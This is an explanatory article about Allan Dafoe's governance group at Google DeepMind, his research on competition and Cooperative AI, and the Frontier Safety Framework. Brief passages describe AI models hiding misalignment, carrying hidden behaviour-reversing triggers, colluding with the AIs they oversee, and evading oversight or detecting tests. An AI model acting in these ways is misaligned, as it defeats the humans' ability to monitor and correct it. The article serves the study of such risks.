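# Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety and Governance group under Allan Dafoe

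## The group, its leader and its place in Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is the part of Google that builds Gemini, the company's main family of AI models. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, leads a small group there, currently called Frontier Strategy and Governance, that studies the dangers of advanced AI and advises the company's leaders about them. The group works on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and on the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Dafoe joined the company in 2021 from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute he had founded.

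In February 2025, Dafoe described the work of his team, then called Frontier Safety and Governance, on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He divided it into three pillars. The first, frontier safety, covers dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. People working on this pillar also forecast when such abilities will arrive and think about how to reduce the risk. Their work led to the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's rules for severe risks from its strongest models. The second pillar, frontier governance, involves advising on norms, policies, regulations and institutions. The third, frontier planning, is the most open-ended. Its staff try to anticipate new problems that could arise on the way to AGI and share their conclusions with Google DeepMind, Google and the public. Dafoe called the team "quite small" but gave no headcount.

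### From Yale to DeepMind

Dafoe started a doctorate at Cornell, in a department known for the social study of technology, and wrote his dissertation at Berkeley on reputation, honour and war. He then taught at Yale. According to his Oxford Martin School staff profile, *Allan Dafoe*, his research at Yale dealt with peace between great powers, specifically what causes peace among liberal states and how far concern for reputation drives leaders to fight.

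Dafoe turned to AI in 2016, with a Yale research group on the global politics of AI. A programme at Oxford followed in 2017, and GovAI counts both as its predecessors. At Oxford, Dafoe directed GovAI within the Future of Humanity Institute. The University of Oxford's *Showing articles associated with Allan Dafoe* lists him as the institute's Senior Research Fellow in the International Politics of AI. He also co-founded the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation by and through AI. In 2021, GovAI left the university to become an independent non-profit, and Dafoe, its founder, left for DeepMind. Ben Garfinkel has since become GovAI's director.

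### Four names

Dafoe's team has had at least four names, and the changes give a rough history of what the company wanted from it.

The earliest team was Long-term Strategy and Governance. In an undated recruiting post on the Effective Altruism Forum, vishal described a team that would map AI's long-term risks and opportunities and recommend better norms and institutions. The team sought political scientists, economists, historians and philosophers. It welcomed technical knowledge, but the post did not mention testing models. A leader of DeepMind's technical safety work commented in support, hoping that researchers could design governance and alignment mechanisms together. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.) Profiles of Dafoe from the same period, including CSER's *Allan Dafoe* and IGCC's *Allan Dafoe*, list him as head of this team.

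AGI Strategy and Governance is the most obscure of the names. It appears in the OECD's undated profile of Lewis Ho, one of the team's researchers. The profile covers Ho's own work on institutions for governing frontier AI, but not the team's remit. The name probably came between the first and the third, but that is a guess.

By July 2024 the team was called Frontier Safety and Governance, and its remit had grown considerably. According to a biography dated 16 July 2024 in Dafoe's *Select Recorded Talks*, he oversaw dangerous capability evaluations, risk assessment and mitigation protocols, and strategy and policy. Google DeepMind described a similar remit in a job advertisement whose deadline, Tuesday 17 September, fits the 2024 calendar. It put evaluating dangerous capabilities and building the Framework ahead of governance and planning.

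The group's name then lost the word "safety". Google DeepMind's *Researcher, Frontier Strategy & Governance* (2026), a job advertisement posted on 23 March 2026, contains the earliest dated use of the present name. In it, Google DeepMind lists the team's tasks as research, briefing senior leaders on priorities for AGI governance, and running strategic initiatives with the policy, safety and responsibility teams. Most of the new researcher's duties involve providing executives with briefings, memos, risk analysis and news of the field. Neither the team's tasks nor the researcher's duties include evaluations or the Framework.

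The group seems to have handed the hands-on safety work to others and returned to something like its first remit, with the company's executives as its main audience, although a single job advertisement is thin evidence for this. A separate vacancy, also undated, supports this reading. Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, FSF Risk Modeling and Governance, DeepMind* is for someone to lead a team that develops the Framework and models the risks it covers, and it does not mention Dafoe's group. Dafoe has meanwhile been promoted. GovAI's *Team* gives his current title as Senior Director of Frontier Strategy & Governance, while some older profiles list him as Director of Frontier Safety and Governance.

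### The case for advising from inside

Dafoe founded a thriving independent institute before going to work for DeepMind, one of the companies it studies. Before 2021 he was already informally advising Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, and Shane Legg, another of its founders. He told 80,000 Hours that he thought this advice could do a lot of good, but that he could do more from inside the company, where he would understand the decisions it faced and could reach many more of the people making them.

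Dafoe gave two reasons for thinking this a good use of a career. First, he argued that the outcome of a crisis or other turning point depends heavily on a few individuals and the ideas they already have. He thinks AGI is probably the most important development in history, and that someone should therefore give those individuals good ideas beforehand. His second reason concerns who the individuals are. An adviser strengthens the person advised, so it matters whether that person understands the stakes, cares about safety, can carry out a plan and has the wisdom to make hard choices. Dafoe judged Hassabis and Legg to be exceptional in these respects.

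In August 2026 Hassabis gave up running Google DeepMind. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* contains the messages that he and Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, sent to staff. Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then chief technology officer, took charge as senior vice president, reporting to Pichai. He now oversees the development of Gemini, frontier research and the Gemini app. Hassabis wrote that he would keep working with Pichai on "strategic and global AGI matters" and would advise Kavukcuoglu.

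This is a mixed result for Dafoe's first reason. The person he came to advise now has more time for the questions Dafoe's group works on, and a brief from Pichai to shape the future of AGI. But Hassabis has handed over daily operations, and an advisory chair has less power than a chief executive. Whether the group has as much influence as before over what to train and when to release it now depends on its standing with Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, about which there is no public evidence. The group is also not alone in working on strategy. In 2026 Google DeepMind hired Jasjeet Sekhon as chief strategy officer. CRN's *Google DeepMind Hires New AI Chief Strategy Leader* describes him as a former Yale professor and chief scientist of the hedge fund Bridgewater. In Pulse 2.0's *Google DeepMind*, Hassabis welcomed Sekhon as a partner on strategy across research, commercialisation and policy.

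The second reason is weaker because it depended on two particular people, and a company can replace its leaders while the adviser stays and strengthens their successors. Dafoe's judgement of character in 2021 therefore cannot justify the arrangement indefinitely. He would need to judge each new leader afresh, and he has no vote on who that is. This is not a criticism of Kavukcuoglu, whom Hassabis credited with championing the mission from the beginning.

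The change also came while Google was under competitive pressure. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that the next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months behind its June target and that senior researchers had left for OpenAI and Anthropic. Outsiders quoted in Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) took the news as a verdict on Google's position in the AI race, and Pichai told staff that they had to keep moving fast. A leader under this sort of pressure has less room to act on good advice, whatever his character. Dafoe is well placed to see this, since he argued in the same interview in which he praised Hassabis and Legg that competition forces people through the doors that technology opens.

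### Neighbours and reporting lines

Several other teams at Google DeepMind work on nearly the same problems, which makes it easy to credit Dafoe's group with too much.

The team closest to Dafoe's group is the AGI Safety & Alignment Team, which works on technical ways to prevent severe harm from AI. In early 2025 its leaders were Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah, Dave Orr and Dafoe, with Legg as executive sponsor. The inclusion of Dafoe, a political scientist, reflects how the team divided its work. Half was alignment and half was frontier safety, which meant developing the Framework and putting it into practice, and so overlapped with the first of Dafoe's pillars. The two teams were still distinct. When Shah compared budgets for safety research that year, he left Dafoe's team out of the technical total because it was one of several that did governance. By 2026 the technical team was recruiting with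 Shah named as its leader. It also counted the first suite of dangerous capability evaluations among its achievements, so Dafoe's group shares credit for that work with at least this team. Another team, Frontier Safety Mitigation, builds defences against dangerous uses of the models, and Google DeepMind places it within Gemini Safety.

Dafoe's group overlaps with Google DeepMind's policy staff on frontier governance. The Foresight Institute's *Séb Krier* lists Krier as Frontier Policy Development Lead, though he is sometimes taken for a member of Dafoe's group. His teammate Pegah Maham works on risk assessment, outside testing and the security of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), according to MATS's *Pegah Maham*. Owen Larter heads Frontier Policy and Public Affairs, according to Frazier and Larter (2026), a June episode of the *Scaling Laws* podcast. So when Google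 DeepMind takes a public position on a law, Dafoe's group may or may not have contributed to it.

Tom Lue, a lawyer and DeepMind's former general counsel, was Vice President of Frontier AI Global Affairs by September 2025, according to Mayer Brown's *Leadership in the Law* (2025). Stanford's profile, *Tom Lue*, lists the legal, public policy, and frontier AI safety and governance teams as part of his job. The profile does not name Dafoe, but the last of these was the name of his group, so he very likely works under Lue. This arrangement gives the group's research a short path into the company's official positions. It also puts the people who study the company's risks under the same executive as the people who defend it in court and argue its case to governments, a constraint that independent researchers do not face.

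At least two review bodies sit above the teams. The AGI Safety Council deals with extreme risks from AGI. Google DeepMind's *AGI Safety Manager*, a 2024 job advertisement, sorts these into misalignment, misuse and structural risks. A structural risk is harm that arises from how AI changes incentives and competition, rather than from any one accident or misuse. A separate team, Responsible Development & Innovation, manages the council's operation. The safety manager would prepare analyses for the council, lead safety reviews of projects and embed with research teams, including Dafoe's. This was the council's first operational hire, so in 2024 it had almost no staff of its own. The other body, the Responsibility and Safety Council, checks projects against Google's AI principles, according to The Decoder.

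It is harder to establish who decides to release a model. According to the job advertisements, the lead researcher on the Framework represents risk assessment in "model launch processes" and helps to judge whether safeguards are good enough for a model to go ahead, while the manager for the AGI Safety Council writes reports that inform decisions. Neither advertisement names the person or body that gives final approval. Kavukcuoglu oversees the development of Gemini and answers to Pichai, so the executive power lies with them. The documented roles in Dafoe's group are all in research, testing and advice, and none of its job descriptions includes a power to stop a release.

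### Staff, alumni and GovAI

The company does not publish a staff list for the group, and only a few members are documented. Lewis Ho, who left a doctorate in economics at Stanford to join DeepMind, is first author on a 2023 paper about international institutions for advanced AI. Lucy Lim worked in the British civil service and then in the office of NATO's chief scientist before joining DeepMind. INSA's *Lucy Lim* lists her as a research scientist in Frontier Safety and Governance.

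Others have clearly worked with Dafoe, but it is less certain which team they were formally on. Toby Shevlane wrote with him at Oxford on whether publishing AI research helps those who would misuse it. Shevlane later led a 2023 paper on evaluating models for extreme risks and co-wrote the 2024 study that tested Gemini models for dangerous capabilities. He has since left DeepMind to run Mantic, an AI forecasting company. Joslyn Barnhart, a political scientist, studied women's suffrage and war with Dafoe before either joined DeepMind. She is a senior research scientist there and a co-author of Ho's paper.

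Shevlane and Barnhart both spent time at GovAI before joining Google DeepMind, and GovAI listed Google DeepMind among the places its programme alumni went in 2025. Researchers at the two organisations also write papers together. Dafoe's website lists Garfinkel, GovAI's director, as a co-author of the 2023 paper on extreme risks, and Robert Trager, who leads GovAI's work on international governance, as a co-author of the paper on international institutions. Dafoe and Garfinkel published together again in 2024, on how competition shapes the internal structure of states.

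After moving to DeepMind, Dafoe also helped govern GovAI for several years, at various times as its president, chair of its advisory board and a trustee. He was a trustee as recently as July 2024. This posed a conflict of interest, because GovAI advises governments on how to regulate AI companies and a senior employee of one such company was helping to oversee it. Around the time of GovAI's relaunch, someone publicly asked whether it would still work on government regulation of AI companies. Staff answered that their earlier work had seldom taken a side on whether there should be more or less regulation, and that they wanted a board without a majority from any one of industry, policy or academia. GovAI took no money from private companies at that point.

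GovAI has a written policy, *Conflict of Interest*, which names Dafoe's dual role as a reason for care. Anyone with a moderate or strong conflict must stay out of the decision, and anyone with a strong one must also refrain from offering opinions that could sway it. These rules are sensible for a vote on a grant or an appointment, but they do less about slower influence, where researchers who hope to work at Google DeepMind, or to write with people there, choose their topics and tone accordingly. Recusal cannot prevent this, and it would happen even if Dafoe had never held a seat at GovAI. He seems to have since left that seat, as GovAI's 2026 list of four directors does not include him and the institute now lists him among its affiliates.

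## Dafoe's research on technology, competition and cooperation

Dafoe did most of his academic work before he joined DeepMind, and much of it is about how much control people have over where technology takes them, a question he first asked as an undergraduate. His answer, roughly, is that a society can choose its own path until it meets a stronger competitor that chose differently. This view recurs in his later writing on AI and explains why he cares so much about cooperation.

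### Why technology is hard to steer

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops and shapes society largely independently of what particular people choose. Scholars in the Cornell department where Dafoe began his doctorate considered it a straw man. They were constructivists, who study how particular people's interests and ideas shaped the design of technologies such as the bicycle and the aeroplane. Dafoe wanted to explain patterns that such detailed histories leave out. One example he gave 80,000 Hours is Moore's law, the exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which has been steady enough to predict years ahead. Another is the recovery of Germany and Japan, whose economies, he said, rebounded from the Second World War in less than a decade.

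Dafoe rejects the idea that these trends are just the sum of what everyone was trying to do, partly because some long-run trends were bad for the people who lived through them. Farming spread even though it probably left the median person less healthy for thousands of years. He therefore looked for something that could push a society in a direction its members did not want.

His explanation has several layers. In the innermost layer, what two people build in a workshop depends mostly on their own ideas. If they want their invention to spread, they need money and must avoid provoking too many opponents. A whole way of life, such as a feudal order or an industrial economy, also needs resources and must survive its neighbours' armies. In his thesis Dafoe added the natural environment as the outermost layer, because a society can withstand every rival and still exhaust the land it lives on. People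 have the most freedom in the innermost layer, and each outer layer eliminates some of what they chose there.

Selection occurs mainly through military and economic competition. A group can ignore a new technology, but if another group uses it to gain wealth or power, the first must adopt it too or lose resources to the second. This rarely requires war, because leaders and firms imagine what a rival could do to them and adapt in advance. Dafoe compares the process to testing wings in a wind tunnel, which lets engineers discard bad designs without crashing aeroplanes.

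This makes the theory hard to test. Dafoe admits that if people adapt to a threat that never arrives, a historian can just as easily attribute the change to an ideology of capitalism or military greatness. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, also pointed out that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, and doesn't plan its cities around a threat from France. Dafoe agreed that military competition has weakened in the modern era, though he thinks warnings about falling behind an adversary still influence domestic politics. To test the theory, he needed a case where the pressure clearly came from outside.

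### Japan gives up the gun

Dafoe chose the case of Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about two and a half centuries, until 1868. The country had firearms when they took power. According to Dafoe, the regime gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them to stop making guns, until the skill was lost. The samurai stayed at the top of a feudal order, and Japan's rulers wanted little contact with the outside world.

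In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships that could move upwind without sails. He demonstrated his cannon, gave the Japanese white flags so they could ask him to stop firing, and promised to return with more ships. About fifteen years of upheaval followed, ending in the Meiji Restoration, whose leaders sent people abroad to learn everything they could about Western industry. By the Second World War, Japan could fight the United States and Britain for control of Asia. Dafoe concludes that the Japanese really had chosen their own path, but that the choice lasted only as long as the West left them alone.

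Smith, in *Five Myths About Early Modern Japan*, calls the familiar story of an isolated country opened by Perry a mythology. The Japanese also never entirely forgot the gun, since villagers kept matchlocks to protect their crops from animals. These corrections do little to weaken Dafoe's argument, because Japan still had nothing that could stop Perry's ships.

China is a bigger problem for Dafoe's theory. It faced Western gunboats earlier than Japan did, yet Meiji Japan modernised its state and Qing China failed to. Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, look for part of the explanation in what the two countries' elites believed. Dafoe could reply that China lost territory and power because it delayed, as his theory predicts. But then competition explains what happens to societies that refuse a technology, not whether they adopt it or how many decades that takes. A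 delay of a few decades would matter a great deal to anyone hoping to steer AI.

### The constructivist objection

Constructivists object that determinism hides the people who make the decisions. In their view, a company that trains a larger model is responsible for doing so, and "we had no choice" is an excuse. The objection is also political, because citizens who hear that AGI is coming whatever they do may stop asking whether they want it, or what else AI could be. Dotson (2015) wrote that scholars of technology already recognise determinism's antidemocratic slant and asked how people come to believe that a technology is unavoidable.

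Dafoe replies that giving people a naive idea of what they can change does not help them. If the system will counteract their efforts in one direction, they should know this so that they can work where the effects will last. He also thinks that constructivists were mostly answering a different question. He imagines scientists who study water by watching the wind and throwing rocks, and an eccentric colleague who notices that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead. The colleague cannot explain the pattern, but the others would be wrong to dismiss it. In a 2015 article on determinism, Dafoe argued that both camps can be right at different scales, since people can be seen making decisions up close, but it takes a view over centuries to see which decisions survived.

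This is a good defence of determinism as a theory of history, but it does not settle the worry about democracy. Dafoe now works for a company that is building AGI, and such a company benefits if the public thinks that someone will build it regardless. He held the theory years before he had the job, so he did not invent it to suit his employer. But the belief can still be self-fulfilling if every developer races because it expects the others to. Dafoe's theory suggests a better answer to the constructivists, which is that if competition takes choices away, competitors who can make and keep an agreement will get some of them back.

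### The seatbelt before the car

Another way to steer is to change the order in which technologies arrive. Advocates of differential technological development want to speed up technologies that make the world safer so that these are ready before the dangerous ones. Dafoe gives the example of the seatbelt, which doesn't need an engine. Someone could have invented it before the car, and drivers would not have gone decades without it. Researchers can similarly prepare a vaccine before a disease spreads. Dafoe regards the whole field of AGI safety as a bet on this approach.

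He doubts whether anyone can pick the better path, for two reasons. First, people would have to find two viable paths where some extra effort would determine which one is taken. Knowing even one viable next step in a technology is enough to build a great business on, so it should be hard to find two that others are not already pursuing. Second, people would have to foresee where each path leads, including the later inventions it makes possible and their side effects. People have a poor record of predicting even the direct effects of a technology.

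Wiblin thought that AI safety partly avoids these problems, since the choice is how much safety work to do, not whether to build safe AI or a deliberately unsafe rival. But companies might have paid for the work anyway. Dafoe's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers worried about AGI developed this method, and it helped make AI assistants good products. Without those researchers, he suggested, the market might have produced it about two years later. He still considers safety research a very good bet, but wants people to look for problems that companies have no commercial reason to solve in time. One example, which might first arise around the time of AGI, is a model hiding its misalignment from its developers.

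Another difficulty is that a safety technology can arrive early and go unused until someone changes the incentives, as the history of the seatbelt shows. When Ford sold belts as a $27 option in the 1950s, only about 2 per cent of buyers took them. Even after the law required belts in new cars, it was decades before most Americans wore them.

### Structural risk

In 2019, analysts mostly sorted the risks of AI into misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) added a third category, structural risk, where the harm comes from changed incentives.

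For example, a state can deter a nuclear attack if enough of its missiles would survive to strike back. If AI helped an enemy track the state's submarines and missile launchers, the state might fear losing them all and be tempted to strike first in a crisis. AI would then have made war more likely, even if no AI system malfunctioned, was misused or served as a weapon. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that in such situations, changing any one person's behaviour would do little to reduce the danger.

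They also argue that existing competition can make AI less safe. One of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in 2018 even though it had detected the victim early enough to brake. Commentators blamed its vision system, but engineers had turned off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting their unit.

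It is not always clear which risks count as structural. Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's technical safety team, commented on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* that "structural" suggests to him that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. This fits the nuclear example, but hardly fits the engineers who disabled a brake. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that the term will have vague boundaries if it covers all risks in which structural causes are especially important. Most disasters involve some mixture of malice, incompetence and bad incentives, so the term is probably more useful as a reminder to check the incentives than as a way to classify risks.

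Dafoe's essay *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (2020) extends the argument from safety to anything else people value. If a competitor can gain an advantage by sacrificing privacy or equality, competition will tend to erode them. One reader objected that competition often improves safety, since people pay extra for safe cars and baby products. Dafoe replied that he meant the part of safety that does not help a developer win.

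He also defined competitive pressure as the extra chance of winning a race that a developer gains by investing a little more. If the developer invests *x*, its rival invests *y*, and the developer's chance of winning is *p*(*x*, *y*), the pressure is the slope ∂*p*/∂*x*. It is close to zero if the outcome is down to chance, or if one side is too far ahead for effort to matter. It can be high when the two are close, and both then put more into winning and less into everything else. Each developer's effort also reduces the other's chances, an effect that neither takes into account, so together they invest too much. On this model, even a careful company can make a race more dangerous by catching up with the leader.

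Dafoe's general writing on AI governance is broad for the same reason. His research agenda, from his time at Oxford, treats the politics between firms, governments and publics as a separate cluster of questions, alongside technical matters and the design of ideal institutions. *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2022), the opening chapter of an Oxford handbook, defines the field as the norms and institutions that shape how people build and deploy AI, together with the research and policy needed to make it go well. Dafoe wants the field's scope to match the size of the challenge. Engineers alone cannot deal with the causes of a car crash if those include career worries and market pressure, so Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted historians and social scientists to join the work. They also wanted countries to start on shared norms while relations were fairly calm.

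### Cooperative AI

AI might itself make such agreements easier to reach. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed a field of research on how AI can help people and machines improve their joint welfare. Dafoe was still at Oxford, but all his co-authors worked at DeepMind. In 2021 he and several collaborators argued for this research to a wider scientific audience in *Nature*.

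The 2020 paper observes that many of AI's most famous victories came in games such as chess and Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Such situations are rare in life, yet around 10 to 15 per cent of machine learning papers' citations to research on interacting agents were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent for economics papers.

Dafoe and his co-authors divide the ability to cooperate into four capacities, and self-driving cars need all of them:

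- **Understanding** is the ability to predict what others will do, which often depends on what they want and believe. A car needs to know whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it.
- **Communication** is the exchange of information that the other side can interpret and trust, such as a warning to the cars behind about debris on the road.
- **Commitment** is the ability to make a promise or threat credible. A driver may let another car into the lane only if it will move on and not stay there.
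- **Institutions** are the surrounding rules and norms, from the side of the road people drive on to the price of entering a crowded city.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why understanding and communication are not always enough. Two players, Row and Column, each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In each cell of the table, Row's payoff comes first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
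| **Row cooperates** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Row defects** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Row gets 0.5 more by defecting, whatever Column does: 1.5 instead of 1 if Column cooperates, and 0 instead of −0.5 if Column defects. The same is true for Column, so both defect and get 0, although both would get 1 if they cooperated. They already understand the game perfectly, and talking does not help because each would break a promise to cooperate. If Row can bind itself to cooperate if and only if Column does, Column gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so it cooperates. If Row instead bound itself to cooperate regardless, Column would defect and get 1.5.

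An institution can have the same effect by making the players meet again. Suppose one defection ends cooperation for good, and each round is followed by another with probability δ. A player who defects gets 1.5 once and nothing afterwards. A player who keeps cooperating can expect a total of 1 + δ + δ² + …, or 1/(1 − δ). Cooperating is therefore the better choice if δ is greater than one third.

Dafoe ranks this work close to alignment in importance. Alignment concerns a person and a machine that acts for that person, whereas Cooperative AI concerns several people or states whose interests partly conflict. In the interview he said that AI could go well even if researchers had solved only 90 per cent of alignment, provided humanity was well coordinated and used AI only where it was safe. He thought it could go badly despite complete success on alignment if great powers used their obedient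 AIs against one another. He called global coordination "almost a necessary and sufficient condition" for a good outcome.

The warning about great powers is convincing, but the optimistic case is less so because it depends on people knowing where their models stop being trustworthy. A deceptive model would hide those limits, and well-coordinated governments could then all make the same mistake.

Wiblin doubted that cooperation needed special effort, since useful agents will have to cooperate anyway and today's chatbots already seem very cooperative. Dafoe replied that being nice is different from being skilled at cooperating. Someone who sends an AI to negotiate wants it to be loyal, and the question is whether two loyal delegates can find a deal that suits both sides. One idea is to put both delegates in a closed system that releases only the final deal, so that neither side reveals private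 information by bargaining.

Dafoe also gave reasons to doubt that AGI would solve coordination problems as a by-product. AIs may have stranger goals than people do and be harder to read. A developer could also hide a trigger in a model that reverses its behaviour, so even inspecting its internal workings might not justify trusting it. He wants AI to become skilled at cooperation early.

### Collusion and coercion

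Skill at cooperating also helps people and machines do harm together, as when firms fix prices or criminals organise. An agent that learns to send messages others believe can also deceive them, and the methods that make promises credible also work for threats. Dafoe and his co-authors accept this but defend the hypothesis that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill are good on the whole. They argue that cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, while gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, as when two chess players both train. They add that large cooperative groups seem to have done better than small parasitic ones in evolution and in history.

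The paper's weak point is the idea that coercive skills cancel out. Its example is nuclear weapons, which according to the paper made the leaders who possess them more cautious and so have not led to more destruction. But in 2025 Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that nuclear brinkmanship had arguably been worse for humanity, in expectation, than the world wars. If he is right, two sides can deter each other for decades and still both be worse off.

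Collusion is a particular problem for AI safety because many safety methods use one AI to watch another, and an overseer that cooperates with the system it is watching is useless. Dafoe called collusion probably one of the biggest downsides of the programme. He also worried that AIs might cooperate so much better with each other than with people that they leave humans behind as trading partners and decision makers.

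Dafoe wants researchers to assess each part of the agenda separately, but he still favours the programme because he thinks global coordination matters so much. His support seems justified for some parts of the agenda. Tools that help people negotiate carry little risk of collusion between AIs, and the 2020 paper suggests that contracts, which need everyone's consent, may favour cooperation over coercion. Making AI agents better at cooperating with each other in general is harder to defend.

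### Other work from before DeepMind

Dafoe co-wrote several other papers on AI in these years. *The Windfall Clause* (2020) proposes that AI companies commit in advance to giving away a significant share of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) argues that companies' ethical principles are not enough and recommends ways for outsiders to check developers' claims, such as third-party audits.

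*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) warned that AI would make existing attacks cheaper and new kinds of attack possible. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), a paper on publishing AI research, Dafoe and Toby Shevlane found that whether publication helps attackers more than defenders varies between fields. They cautioned AI researchers against simply copying the disclosure norms of computer security, where flaws are often easier to fix.

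Dafoe also helped run two surveys. In the 2016 survey, 352 AI researchers collectively gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform humans at every task within 45 years. They expected it to write a good high-school essay by 2026, but chatbots did so years earlier. In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults, of whom 41 per cent supported developing AI and 22 per cent opposed it. Eighty-two per cent agreed that AI and robots need careful management.

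## The Frontier Safety Framework and its use on Gemini models

In May 2023, Toby Shevlane, Dafoe and many co-authors, some from rival companies, published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They proposed that developers combine dangerous capability evaluations with alignment evaluations, which test how a model tends to behave, including whether it would use its abilities for harm without being asked. Developers would use the results to decide whether to continue training a model, whether to release it, how well to guard it and what to tell outsiders.

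Two other documents from that year helped prepare for the framework. In *Levels of AGI*, Dafoe and colleagues graded AI systems by how well and how widely they perform, to provide a common way of measuring progress towards AGI. Before the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November, Google DeepMind published its safety policies at the British government's request, including how it thought safeguards should grow with a model's capabilities.

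The company turned these ideas into the Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Dafoe signed the announcement of version 1.0 with Anca Dragan and Helen King. That signature and his own account of his team's work are good evidence that he had a leading part in it. The evidence for his involvement in later versions is weaker. He did not sign *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), which announced version 3.0, and version 3.1 was announced only in a dated note on the same page. Signatures are a rough guide to who did the work, but these are consistent with the job advertisements, which suggest that the Framework has moved to other teams.

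### One model's path through version 3.1

The current rules are in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1*, published on 17 April 2026. Suppose Google trains a new Gemini model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

Google starts by identifying risks. It has chosen four areas where severe harm seems most likely: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined area for automated AI research and misalignment. Staff write specific scenarios for each area. One scenario for this model might be a criminal gang using it to attack a power grid.

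Before the first release outside the company, staff test the model against these scenarios with early warning evaluations. They give it tools and extra computing power, because an attacker would do the same. When further training produces a new version, they check whether it is materially more capable. They repeat the full assessment only if the improvement could undermine their earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

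Google sets the alert threshold for cyberattacks slightly below the Critical Capability Level (CCL), so a model that crosses it could reach the CCL before the next full assessment. If the model crosses the threshold, staff must work out how close it is to the CCL and write a response plan. The plan will usually involve new safeguards, but if staff judge the risk acceptable and the CCL still distant, they may move the alert threshold instead. This is reasonable when a test has turned out to be too easy, but a company in a hurry could also do it to avoid acting on a warning.

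Further tests show that the model has reached the cyber CCL. Staff train it to refuse dangerous requests, monitor how people use it, verify users and patch jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). They test these defences by attacking them and estimate the remaining risk. They must also write a safety case, a documented argument that this risk is acceptable. An "appropriate governance function" reviews all this, and Google may release the model only if that function approves.

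Google's own employees could be using the model in the meantime. For cyber and other misuse risks, version 3.1 requires these safeguards only for outside releases, because Google thinks background checks and access restrictions already deal with misuse by insiders. But models that can speed up AI research need the same review before high-risk internal use, such as automating that research.

### Seven thresholds

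The cyber threshold is one of five CCLs. Version 3.1 also introduced two Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which mark risks that are significant but less than severe. In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and ML R&D stands for machine learning research and development.

| Threshold | A model reaches it when it... | Recommended security level |
|---|---|---|
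| **CCL:** CBRN uplift 1 | helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| **CCL:** Cyber uplift 1 | helps enough with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| **CCL:** Harmful manipulation 1 (exploratory) | can change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| **CCL:** ML R&D acceleration 1 | has been used to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | 3 |
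| **CCL:** ML R&D automation 1 | can do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | 4 |
| **TCL:** CBRN uplift | creates a material risk of attacks that cause significant but not severe harm | None given |
| **TCL:** Stealth and situational awareness | knows enough about its situation, and evades basic oversight well enough, that Google cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control | None given |

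The security levels follow the research institute RAND's five-level scale for protecting model weights. Google added level 2+, which combines RAND's level 2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals, such as staff who look for insider threats and a response team on duty around the clock. Google adopts RAND's goals for each level but not its list of concrete measures.

All seven thresholds concern what a model can do or has done. Testing what a model tends to do, the other half of the 2023 proposal, happens later, when staff estimate the remaining risk from misalignment. A model at the stealth TCL can pass if Google judges it very unlikely to have the dangerous tendencies. That judgement is difficult because a model with enough situational awareness to reach this threshold might also detect when Google is testing it.

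The Framework also leaves out most of what Dafoe wrote about before he joined Google DeepMind. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which he co-wrote with other researchers at the company, divides the risks of AGI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It concentrates on the first two and leaves structural risks to governance, since no single developer can remove them with a technical fix. Version 3.1 of the Framework mentions structural risks only as something automated AI research could make worse.

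### What changed between versions

Google DeepMind lists three earlier versions:

- **Version 1.0 (17 May 2024)** introduced CCLs for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and ML R&D, with a plan to test models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning.
- **Version 2.0 (4 February 2025)** recommended a RAND security level for each misuse CCL, made safety cases part of the standard process and added a first approach to deceptive alignment, the risk that a model purposely undermines human control.
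- **Version 3.0 (22 September 2025)** added the manipulation CCL and extended safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced ML R&D abilities.

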